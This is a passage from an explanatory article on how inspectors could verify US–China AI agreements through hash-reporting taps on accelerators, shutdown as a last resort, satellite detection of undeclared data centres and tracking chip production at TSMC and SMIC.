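A guarantee processor would reduce how much had to be disclosed about the accelerator. But the Chinese designer would have to connect the processor, and the inspectors would have to doubt the measurements it received. If the inspectors surrounded the chips instead, they wouldn't need to see the accelerator's design files or SMIC's process data, and it would hardly matter whether the designer had used software from Empyrean or Synopsys.

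Design tools would still matter for the small processors in the taps, but each government could have its own processors made with tools it trusts. China could probably do this without foreign software, because a circuit that only calculates hashes doesn't need the newest manufacturing process. The same arrangement would let Chinese inspectors check an American data centre without relying on Nvidia's assurances.

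China could withdraw its consent at any time, but not secretly, because the hashes would stop arriving. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear agreements. If the inspectors couldn't settle a doubt, the owner could switch the accelerators off while they watched, since no hidden circuit can compute without power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and treats a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort.

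None of this equipment helps with a data centre that China hasn't declared. Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden sites the weakest point in any agreement. Satellites reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Chinese accelerators made on older processes need more power, which would make a hidden site somewhat easier to find.

For new chips, Koopmanschap and Barten rely on tracking production, which is feasible because TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. American officials have some influence over TSMC but very little over SMIC. Under the plan Koopmanschap and Barten describe, any factory that inspectors can't track would have to stop making AI chips. Beijing would therefore have to choose between letting foreign inspectors into SMIC and stopping AI chip production there.
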